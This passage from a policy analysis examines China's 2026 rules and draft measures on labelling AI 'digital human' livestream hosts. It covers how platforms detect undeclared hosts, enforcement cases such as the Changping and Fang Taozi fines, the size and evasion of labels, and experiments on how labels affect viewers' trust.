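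Ma's concern is reasonable, but forwarding notices is a slow way to deal with a stream that ends at midnight. A mistaken suspension would cost the brand an evening's sales, so the CAC could limit immediate suspension to serious harm, such as impersonation or false medical advice. For a missing label, which the brand can fix in a minute, it could have platforms start with a warning.

### Replays and reposted clips

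At midnight, Douyin saves the live stream as a replay file. The provider's duty to write metadata applies only to files, so Douyin may find no implicit label in the replay. It does have the brand's declaration, so under the Labelling Measures it would tell viewers that the replay "may" be AI-generated, next to a picture already labelled "AI-generated digital human". The brand could avoid this by exporting a recording from the provider's software, which would include the metadata, and uploading that instead.

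Even if the metadata were complete, the next platform could not tell from it that the file shows a digital human, because a virtual saleswoman and an AI video of a mountain lake get the same value. Unless the standards committee adds an entry for digital humans, platforms will have to find the "digital human" label by examining the picture or rely on what uploaders tell them.

The next morning, the brand cuts a 20-second highlight from the stream. Article 35 of the Livestream Measures generally treats such clips as advertisements when they promote a product, so the brand must also comply with advertising law. Article 13 of the draft rules would require the label for all 20 seconds. If the provider had already embedded the label in the video, the brand would not need to add it. A distributor or marketing agency that made its own version would probably also be a service user and have the same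 duty.

If a disappointed shopper records the eczema claim and posts it on Xiaohongshu as a warning, she must declare that the clip contains AI content. She probably would not also be a service user under the draft, because she copied a broadcast without using the digital human service. Xiaohongshu would be responsible for the label either way, as a distribution platform.

Reposting can make a label too small even if nobody tampers with it. If a news account places the vertical clip in the middle of a horizontal video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the clip's height has to shrink from 1,920 to 1,080 pixels, and its 54-pixel letters shrink to about 30. The minimum is still 54 because the new picture's shortest side is also 1,080 pixels. The brand could prevent this only by starting with letters 96 pixels tall, which would make the label more than half as wide as the original picture. It is more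 practical for the news account or its platform to add a new label.

### Finding undeclared digital humans

Unlike the brand in this example, a dishonest seller would not declare its digital human host, and Douyin would share responsibility for the missing label under Article 13. The draft's labelling sentence does not specify how a platform should find undeclared hosts, and the Labelling Measures also leave this largely to platforms.

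The easiest check uses the identity records that platforms must already keep for human hosts. A stream with no registered human host is probably using a digital human. If the seller registers an employee but shows an invented face, the face won't match the employee's record. The check fails if the digital human closely resembles the employee.

Douyin could also search the video for the characters "数字人" ("digital human") or "AI生成" ("AI-generated"), which would find sellers who labelled the host but forgot to declare it. The same face in forty shops at once would be suspicious, as would a host who talks for 20 hours without a drink. Moderators could ask a host they suspect is virtual to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face, though better software will probably make digital humans able to do this.

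Image analysis can look for lips that don't match the speech, or for hair and hands that pass through clothing. But buyers who follow Huang's advice will already have tested for these faults. The best products will therefore be both the hardest to detect and the most likely to deceive shoppers.

Even good detection software would make many errors. For example, if 200 of 10,000 streams used an undeclared digital human, software that finds 90% of them would catch 180. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,800 human hosts, it would flag 196 real people, more than half of all the hosts flagged.

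Labelling a real saleswoman a "digital human" would embarrass her and be bad for business. The Labelling Measures forbid improper labelling that harms other people's interests, and the Livestream Measures require platforms to let sellers challenge penalties. Platform staff would need to check flagged streams before acting. A large platform could feasibly check 376 streams, and a quick video call would settle many cases.

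If a platform still can't tell whether a stream uses a digital human, it could label it, for example, "疑似数字人" (suspected digital human). This label contains the three required characters and would extend the existing "suspected AI" notice to digital humans. It is better suited to a short check than to a whole evening, because an honest host who is wrongly labelled could lose most of her customers in three hours.

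Beauty filters are likely to cause many of the false alarms. They smooth the skin and reshape the face, and can leave the same blurred edges as a face swap. Douyin can take its own filters into account because it knows when a seller has turned them on, but it doesn't know about filters that run on the seller's computer before the picture reaches the app.

Software trained to detect AI may find none in a digital human controlled by a live performer. Identity records may not help either, because the seller may honestly register the performer as the host, and her face will never match the figure on the screen. A platform would do best to let sellers declare "human-driven digital human" as a separate category, since labelling such a stream "suspected AI" would misinform viewers.

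### The rules platforms already have

Platforms already have some of this in place. Douyin has required prominent labels on AI-generated content since 2023, and Sixth Tone's *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny* reported that the platform also promised severe punishment for illegal content.

In March 2024 Douyin acted against abusive virtual humans. Yicai's *Chinese TikTok Cracks Down on Inappropriate AI Content* described videos of invented foreigners who said they wanted to live in China and marry a Chinese citizen, and others that used love songs or financial tips to draw viewers into paid courses and chat groups. Douyin said it would use technology to find offensive videos, remove the accounts' followers and ban the accounts. This suggests that it can recognise at least some virtual humans. But it was looking for familiar types of scam, which are easier to find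 than an ordinary virtual sales host that merely lacks a label.

Other platforms limit how many people see unlabelled content. Xiaohongshu announced such a policy on 13 February 2026, after users complained about realistic Seedance 2.0 videos that impersonated public figures (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Seedance 2.0 is a video model from ByteDance, Douyin's owner.

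In August 2026 another short-video platform introduced rules specifically for AI in sales videos. Fan 樊 (2026) discusses them in the commentary *AI带货须亮明“身份”*, without naming the platform. Creators must add an AI label when they post, and whatever the AI shows must match the real product. The platform limits the distribution of videos that break the labelling rule. Fan wants it to specify the label's position, size and duration too, because sellers can otherwise use tiny letters or show the label only for an instant. Fan also calls for better channels for reports and appeals.

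Reduced distribution is a convenient penalty for platforms because software can apply it immediately and reverse it later. A reversal can repair much of the damage to a recorded video, but a livestream loses its audience while the seller waits for an answer, so platforms would have to decide livestream appeals within minutes.

The CAC is also trying to make platforms' labelling more uniform. On 12 May 2026 it issued a policy on labels for short videos after a pilot with 12 platforms, including Douyin and Kuaishou, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling*. If "digital human" were added to these platforms' existing labelling menus, creators could make the declaration in a few seconds, but the live checks would be expensive.

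### Beijing's draft security standard

In May 2026 the city of Beijing released its own draft standard for virtual digital humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*. The city's police proposed it, and the city's market regulator would issue it. Local standards in China are normally voluntary, but buyers can write them into contracts and inspectors may use them as a guide to good practice.

The Beijing draft also calls for the label "digital human" on virtual hosts. It gives this as one example of a clear label, along with "AI生成" at the start and end of a text and a moving watermark at the opening of a video. Labels should be easy to see without obstructing the content. The draft sets no minimum size and does not require the words to stay on screen throughout.

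It is stricter about hidden labels than the national standard, which leaves invisible watermarks optional. A digital human's output, or the 3D model behind it, should carry an invisible watermark that software can still read after compression, cropping and interference. Xiaohongshu could have used such a watermark to recognise the shopper's phone recording even without metadata, if the platform had the software to read it.

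People whose faces, voices or movements are used to create a virtual human must give clear consent. When the service ends, the company should delete the training, annotation and configuration data so that nobody can recover them, record how it deleted them and check that the deletion worked. The brand and Douyin would still have to keep records of the sales stream, so the reasonable approach is to delete the data that could be used to recreate the host and keep the recordings as evidence.

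The draft also calls for an emergency stop, which would have been useful at 10:40 p.m. It has special rules for five fields:

- Government digital humans may give advice but may not approve applications or impose penalties.
- In banking, each figure should have a fixed link to a real member of staff and an institution.
- Medical professionals should check the content of medical figures.
- Educational figures for minors need a special mode.
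- Accounts of digital humans in social and entertainment apps need real-name verification.

Online selling is one of the main uses of digital humans, but it is not among the five, so a digital sales host would have to meet only the general requirements.

### Penalties under Article 24

The April draft has three levels of penalties, according to CTILS. The authorities can first issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

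A missing label would normally lead to the first level. The false claim about eczema could lead to the third if a customer stopped her treatment because of it and became seriously ill.

The brand's maximum fine for a missing label would stay at 100,000 yuan, which the Livestream Measures already allow. Chinese law on administrative penalties also bars the authorities from fining a company twice for the same act. The draft's fines would matter more to the provider, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Labelling Measures contain no fines of their own.

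For a large company, even 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) is a small expense. Suspension is the more serious threat, especially to a provider whose customers would all lose their hosts during a shopping festival. Mondaq notes that other laws could bring heavier penalties, and expects the work on consent, labels, filings and reviews to make digital humans more expensive to use in marketing.

### Should small firms have the same duties?

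Ma calls the draft's approach "one-size-fits-all". Large platforms already have software and staff to review content, because earlier rules required them. Small platforms would have to pay for them from much smaller incomes, which Ma fears could hold back their development. Ma recommends varying the duties with a company's size, number of users and level of risk, and introducing them gradually, with regular reviews.

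Ma's model is the European Union's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The comparison works well for Douyin and its smaller rivals but less well for the brand, because the Act regulates online intermediaries and not the advertisers who use them.

The draft is a little more flexible than Ma's criticism suggests. It requires technical capacity and staff "commensurate" with the scale of a company's operations, as Ma notes when summarizing it. A shop with two employees would not need a control room, but it would still need some form of monitoring, an emergency plan and logs, and the draft does not specify how much is enough.

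One argument for uniform duties is that a small seller's fake saleswoman misleads shoppers just as much as a national brand's does. Yu Xun's point that ordinary people can now publish digital humans supports this view. An exemption for small accounts would also be easy to exploit, because a seller could divide its business among twenty of them.

These arguments are convincing for the label, which is cheap, but weaker for monitoring and staffing, which cost a small firm much more per sale. Chen suggests sorting digital humans by risk, with licences and full audits for medical diagnosis and financial transactions, and lighter supervision for entertainment and basic customer service. Risk is a better guide than size alone, because a two-person company with a fake doctor can do more harm than a large museum with a virtual guide.

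Providers could handle most of the compliance work for small sellers by building the label, the logs and an emergency stop into their software. As Huang reads Article 15, sellers would still have to make sure these features worked.

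## Labels in practice in 2026: enforcement, evasion and effects on viewers

Chinese authorities acted against AI content on a large scale in 2026. Most of the digital human cases they published involved false health claims, invented experiences or stolen faces, which are illegal with or without a label, and a missing label was seldom the main complaint.

### Cases about missing labels

The clearest exception came on 12 February 2026, when the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms that had carried AI content without the mandatory labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) lists both social media and e-commerce platforms as affected. Xiaohongshu announced its limits on unlabelled AI posts the next day. The reported reason was users' complaints about Seedance 2.0, but the timing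 suggests that pressure from the CAC contributed to the decision.

A much larger labelling drive followed in May, and AI was only one part of it. The drive grew out of a campaign against staged videos that the CAC had begun in January, according to a commentary by the regional broadcaster Shanxi Network Radio and Television. Since May, anyone who uploads a short video has had to choose one of six tags, which CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) lists:

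- contains fictional or staged content;
- contains AI-generated content;
- contains marketing;
- reposted content;
- personal opinion;
- no label needed.

The last tag is for recordings of real life, and viewers don't see it. About a month after the rollout, CCTV reporters tried to upload videos to the 12 pilot platforms. Ten required a tag. JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish without one, although both companies had been in the pilot since March.

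By 10 July, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos for breaking the tagging rules and penalised more than 21,000 accounts. They had also corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times, or over 20,000 times a day. The CAC didn't break these figures down by tag in its notice, so the share that concerned AI is unknown. The 18 accounts named in the notice had all posted untagged staged scenes, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child or a quarrel between a woman and her mother-in-law. The CAC didn't accuse any of them there of using AI.

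The 1.275 million figure is therefore not a count of AI labels. It does show that platforms can correct labels in large numbers, and that they did so about five times as often as they removed videos. Correcting the label is a reasonable way to treat uploaders who chose the wrong tag by mistake.

The six tags also overlap. A clip of the cosmetics brand's virtual host contains AI, marketing and arguably fiction. The drive requires uploaders to choose one tag, so a brand that chose "contains marketing" could get through the upload screen without mentioning AI. The Labelling Measures would still require it to declare the AI, but a moderator who checked only that the clip had a tag would miss the omission.

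### The campaign against AI misuse

On 30 April the CAC opened a four-month campaign against AI-made disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality "digital swill" (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). It was the second such campaign in two years. This one also covered security threats from digital humans, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

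The CAC's 2 September progress report on the campaign's second stage lists more than 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalised, and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. It describes seven groups of typical cases, none of them about missing labels. Digital humans appear by name only in the group on false information, where accounts used them to sell goods with false claims that misled old people. The group on impersonation covers swapped faces and cloned voices, which may include some digital humans.

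Only a small part of the 5.61 million items can confidently be linked to digital humans. The total also includes violent videos, rewritten classics such as *Journey to the West*, and disturbing cartoons aimed at children. The CAC mentions labels only once, when it reports that Doubao, Qwen and other chatbot services had tightened their labelling.

The campaign may still have made undeclared hosts easier to find. Douyin, Kuaishou, Taobao and other platforms enlarged their libraries of known faces and voices and introduced real-time face checks. These tools should work well against a copy of a famous actress, but less well against an invented face unless it had appeared in an earlier case.

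### Two fines that a label would not have prevented

A company in Beijing's Changping district used a virtual host in its shop's livestream to sell ordinary food, and the host said the food would strengthen the immune system. The district's market regulator ordered the company to stop and fined it 5,000 yuan (about $740). Xinhua, reporting on 7 September, called this the first case of its kind in Beijing since the Livestream Measures took effect.

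The regulator applied the Anti-Unfair Competition Law because the health claims about the food could mislead consumers. A human host would have broken the same law by making those claims, and a "digital human" label on the screen would not have made them true. The fine was half the minimum that the Livestream Measures set for a seller who refuses to add the AI notice.

In the same batch of cases, a Shenzhen company was fined 250,000 yuan for selling ordinary food to old people as a cure for high blood pressure and similar conditions. Several customers stopped taking their medicine, and some had brain haemorrhages. Xinhua doesn't mention AI in that case. The difference between the two fines probably reflects the harm done, and using a virtual host to persuade someone to give up medication would presumably bring a much larger penalty than 5,000 yuan.

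The second fine concerned Fang Taozi (方桃子), the computer-generated heroine of an AI drama series. Her account gained more than 400,000 followers in 30 days, and an advertisement of up to 20 seconds was priced at 168,000 yuan. In early August she appeared in her first advertisement, for coloured contact lenses, and said she had worn them comfortably all day. The video came down within days. On 13 November the market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district fined the company behind her 68,288 yuan (about $10,000), according to Cover News's *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* (2026).

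The regulator found that the company had invented the experience of using the product, and also ordered it to stop advertising medical devices. China regulates coloured lenses in the same risk class as pacemakers, and their advertisements normally need official approval in advance. A label would have solved neither problem. Fang Taozi was already famous as an AI actress, and the public objected because software cannot wear lenses.

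Lawyers disagree about what else a digital human may advertise. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Sanxiang Metropolis Daily in *AI数字人“亲测有效”？* (2026) that a wholly invented figure cannot endorse any product, because the law requires endorsers to have used what they recommend. Zhu Wei of the China University of Political Science and Law told Cover News that such figures should not be barred from all endorsements, since the Advertising Law was written before they existed. Zhu considered a medical device's lack of approval enough to justify the Fang Taozi fine.

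Under both views, the cosmetics brand is fairly safe if its host reads out the ingredients and the price but doesn't say that the cream has improved her skin. Zhi also warned against treating the label as a general excuse. A seller who labels a digital human is still responsible for false claims and fake goods.

### Cases where a label could have helped

Some deceptions depend more on the viewer believing the presenter is real. Cover News describes three of the cases below, and Legal Daily's *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护* (2026) describes the imitation newsreaders.

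| Case | What viewers were likely to believe | What a clear label would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Xiaohai", a tearful digital human who needed one last order in a sales contest | A poor child needed their help | A great deal, because there was no child to help |
| A white-coated "expert" who sold nappies | A researcher at a national laboratory vouched for them | A great deal; the seller had hidden the AI label where few people would notice it |
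| AI newsreaders who sold slimming and sleep products | A television news programme had covered the products | Something, although some videos of this kind already had an AI label |
| A copy of the actress Wu Yue that sold cosmetics | Wu recommended them | Less, because shoppers could assume that she had licensed her double |

A Chengdu woman bought three boxes of the nappies and asked to return them after a day because they absorbed poorly and had irritated her baby's skin. A visible label might have saved her the money, but only if she had also concluded that an invented researcher was no evidence of quality.

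As with a copied sales host, the label "digital human" would be accurate whether or not Wu Yue had authorised the digital copy. Fans who know that celebrities license their faces might even take the label as a sign that the copy was authorised.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidelines

The court's guidelines of 7 September deal with stolen faces through consent. An account in the People's Court Daily sets out the main rules on digital replicas:

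- Making a recognisable virtual figure from someone's name or image without consent, and using or publishing it, infringes that person's rights.
- The same applies to training software on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation of its tone and manner.
- Making a virtual figure misbehave or spread falsehoods can infringe the real person's right to reputation if it lowers their standing.
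- Customers can receive punitive damages if a seller uses AI to impersonate a celebrity and this amounts to fraud.

A shopper who bought cream from a fake Wu Yue would find it harder to prove fraud if the "digital human" label had been on screen throughout, though she could argue that the label did not show that the double was unauthorised.

The guidelines also help people who have been copied. A generative AI provider becomes liable if its service produces infringing content and it fails to act after a complaint. Xinhua notes that someone facing serious and irreversible harm may ask a court for an injunction without waiting for a full trial. If many customers sued, a seller could also pay far more in damages than a 5,000 yuan fine. But most people won't sue over a product like face cream, so regulators will probably still have to deal with small frauds.

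### Tiny text and the meaning of "prominent"

Two lawyers in the Legal Daily article disagree about sellers who put the AI label in tiny letters in a corner. Wang Jun of the Tao'an law firm blames the rules, which he says require a prominent label but don't specify its size or position in detail. Li Dawei of the Jingshi law firm calls the practice a typical violation.

For video, Wang's statement is wrong. Under the labelling standard's 5% rule, the letters on an ordinary phone video must be at least 54 pixels tall. A seller who used 20-pixel letters would break the rule, and an inspector could prove it by measuring a screenshot. Li is therefore right about tiny letters, but the standard allows labels in a corner.

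The Measures themselves contain no numbers, which may be what Wang meant, but they require providers to follow the mandatory standard. If an advertising lawyer can overlook that requirement, many small sellers probably do too.

His complaint is stronger on the points that the standard leaves open. The standard sets no minimum contrast for labels on video and has no rule about buttons or product cards that cover them. The 5% rule applies to letters in the picture, and notices that an app shows around the player, such as the six tags, seem to have no equivalent minimum. The minimum size is also relative to the picture, so it doesn't account for a 75-year-old viewer's eyesight.

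Officials could also fix the contrast problem by setting a minimum contrast ratio. International web accessibility guidelines set it at 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text against its background. A dark box behind the label would usually meet that minimum, whatever the host was wearing.

The April draft has the same weakness, since it calls for a "prominent" label without giving measurements. But it also requires the label to be displayed continuously, which would make violations much easier to prove. A single screenshot of an unlabelled digital human would usually be enough, whereas under the present rule for recorded video, a screenshot from the middle of an advertisement can't prove a violation because the label may have appeared in the first two seconds.

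Better evidence would be particularly useful against the sellers Wang describes. They send old people imitation news reports through targeted feeds and private chat groups, where inspectors rarely see them, and close their accounts when complaints arrive. A relative who opens the video halfway through could still take a useful screenshot before it disappears. Wang adds that regulators base many advertising fines on the fee paid for the advertisement, which they often can't determine, so the fines end up low.

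### Paying to leave the label out

Sellers can also hide the label entirely. Cover News's reporter made a 27-second sales video with a popular AI tool that, for an extra fee, let users hide the words "AI-generated" when exporting.

Selling files without a visible label may be legal, because the Labelling Measures have an exception for customers who ask for them. But when anyone can buy this as an extra, the exception mostly benefits people who have a reason to hide the label. A provider that keeps the required logs may be following the rules even if its customer breaks them by publishing the clip without a label.

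Such videos are cheap to make. Sanxiang Metropolis Daily reported that one app charged 48 yuan (about $7) a week and turned a photograph of fruit into an eight-second sales pitch within minutes. When the reporter asked for a video of a medical worker promoting a medicated plaster, the app made it, although advertisers are not allowed to use medical staff in this way. Refusing such requests would prevent more harm than adding a "digital human" label to the videos.

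The labelling sentence in Article 13 of the April draft has no similar exception for customers who ask for an unlabelled file. If the CAC adopted it unchanged, a provider that sold unlabelled virtual presenters would take a greater risk because it would share responsibility for the missing label. Agencies would have a fair case for an exception covering draft files that only they and their clients will see.

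### Do viewers notice labels and believe them?

Experiments suggest that people generally accept an AI label when they see one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, reviews an earlier experiment in which Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs. All ten led participants to believe that the content was AI-generated or edited, but participants' trust in the label depended on its design. In research by Epstein and colleagues on label wording, people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

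"Digital human" sounds neutral, which is fair to honest sellers, but it is less informative than "AI generated". Study participants also pay more attention than people who watch a sales stream while doing something else, so these results show that viewers can understand a label, but not how many would notice one on Douyin.

Labels can affect how people look at a face. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded viewers' eye movements and electrical brain activity as they looked at labelled real and AI-generated faces. Real and generated faces produced brain responses of the same size on three standard measures, but viewers' fixations were shorter on generated faces, regardless of the label. The study also cites earlier findings that people respond less emotionally to a face they believe is fake. This suggests labels could help in cases like Xiaohai's,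 where the seller was exploiting pity.

According to the same study, viewers can't detect the influence of a wrong label because they can't check the label against the face. This supports the objection to using one label for both software and performers. If people read "digital human" as "AI" and respond more coldly to a virtual singer whom a performer is controlling live, they won't know they have misjudged her.

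The study showed participants images of faces in a laboratory, which differs considerably from watching a host talk for three hours. It found that a label's position affects how viewers divide their attention between the label and the picture. A permanent label would keep their attention divided throughout a broadcast, and a badly placed one could distract shoppers from the product the whole time.

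In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched a mixture of real and AI-generated clips. Viewers' beliefs about a clip affected their gaze more than whether it was real, and just knowing that a clip might be AI-generated could turn passive watching into a search for faults.

This study did not test labels, and its clips showed physical scenes instead of salespeople. A permanent "digital human" label might keep shoppers looking for odd fingers and badly matched lips, or it might stop them looking because it tells them the presenter is artificial. A definite label seems more likely to stop them, while Douyin's weaker notice that content "may" be AI-generated seems more likely to keep them looking.

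### Trust, persuasion and sales

Disclosure often lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI because they saw its use as less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 participants liked identical paintings less and found them less beautiful when they were labelled "AI-generated".

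Not every study finds such an effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most earlier work. Half the participants saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and the other half saw the same article without a label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

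People who trust a message less aren't necessarily less persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

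The conflict is smaller than it looks, because trusting an author is different from agreeing with an argument. A reader can judge a policy argument on its merits without knowing who wrote it, but a sales host often asks viewers to trust the host's own experience. *Conditional trust pathways in live-streaming commerce*, a study of shoppers' responses to human and AI hosts, describes livestream selling as a business in which hosts share their own trials and experience of products. A claim such as "This cream cured my eczema" can be true only if the host is a person who had eczema.

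A label should therefore reduce trust in claims based on personal experience much more than in claims that sound factual. The Changping host's claim about immunity sounded factual. A shopper could read and believe the "digital human" label and still buy the food because the claim sounded scientific.

The loss of trust also gives sellers a reason to print the label in tiny letters or pay for an unlabelled export. A brand that displays its label clearly may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is a good argument for enforcing the rule strictly once it exists.

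### The risk for unlabelled content

Labels may also make people trust unlabelled content more. Researchers who study false news call this the "implied truth effect": when some false headlines carried warnings, those without one seemed more accurate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a related finding, the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are looking at a mixture of AI and human work. Douyin's feed also contains both AI and human work.

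As the label becomes more reliable, shoppers learn to trust hosts without it, so each undeclared digital human that goes undetected may deceive a larger share of its audience. If a platform catches 180 of 200, fewer people meet a fake host, and the rule would probably still do more good than harm. The balance is less certain if platforms catch only a third.

The EEG study suggests labelling human-made content as well. A platform could mark a host as human after a live identity check, so that a missing label would look suspicious. Under the short-video drive, by contrast, viewers don't see the "no label needed" tag, so a genuine family video and an undeclared AI advertisement can look the same.

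### Testing a label that never leaves the screen

No published experiment appears to have tested a continuous label on a virtual host. Continuous display should help viewers who join late. Its effect on those who stay is harder to predict, because they have hours to notice the label but may also stop noticing it, as television viewers do with a channel's logo.

Before the draft rules take effect, Douyin could test how the "digital human" label affects viewers. It could show all viewers of a computation-driven host the AI notice that is already required, and add the words "digital human" for a randomly chosen half. It could then compare purchases, returns and complaints between the two groups, and ask some viewers whether they thought the host was a person. For human-driven hosts, many of which currently need no label, it could compare a label with no label.

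The trial would have to be large, because most viewers never buy anything. If 3% of viewers normally buy and the extra words reduced this to 2.7%, the trial would need about 48,000 viewers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory could hardly recruit that many people, but a large platform could reach them in a few evenings.
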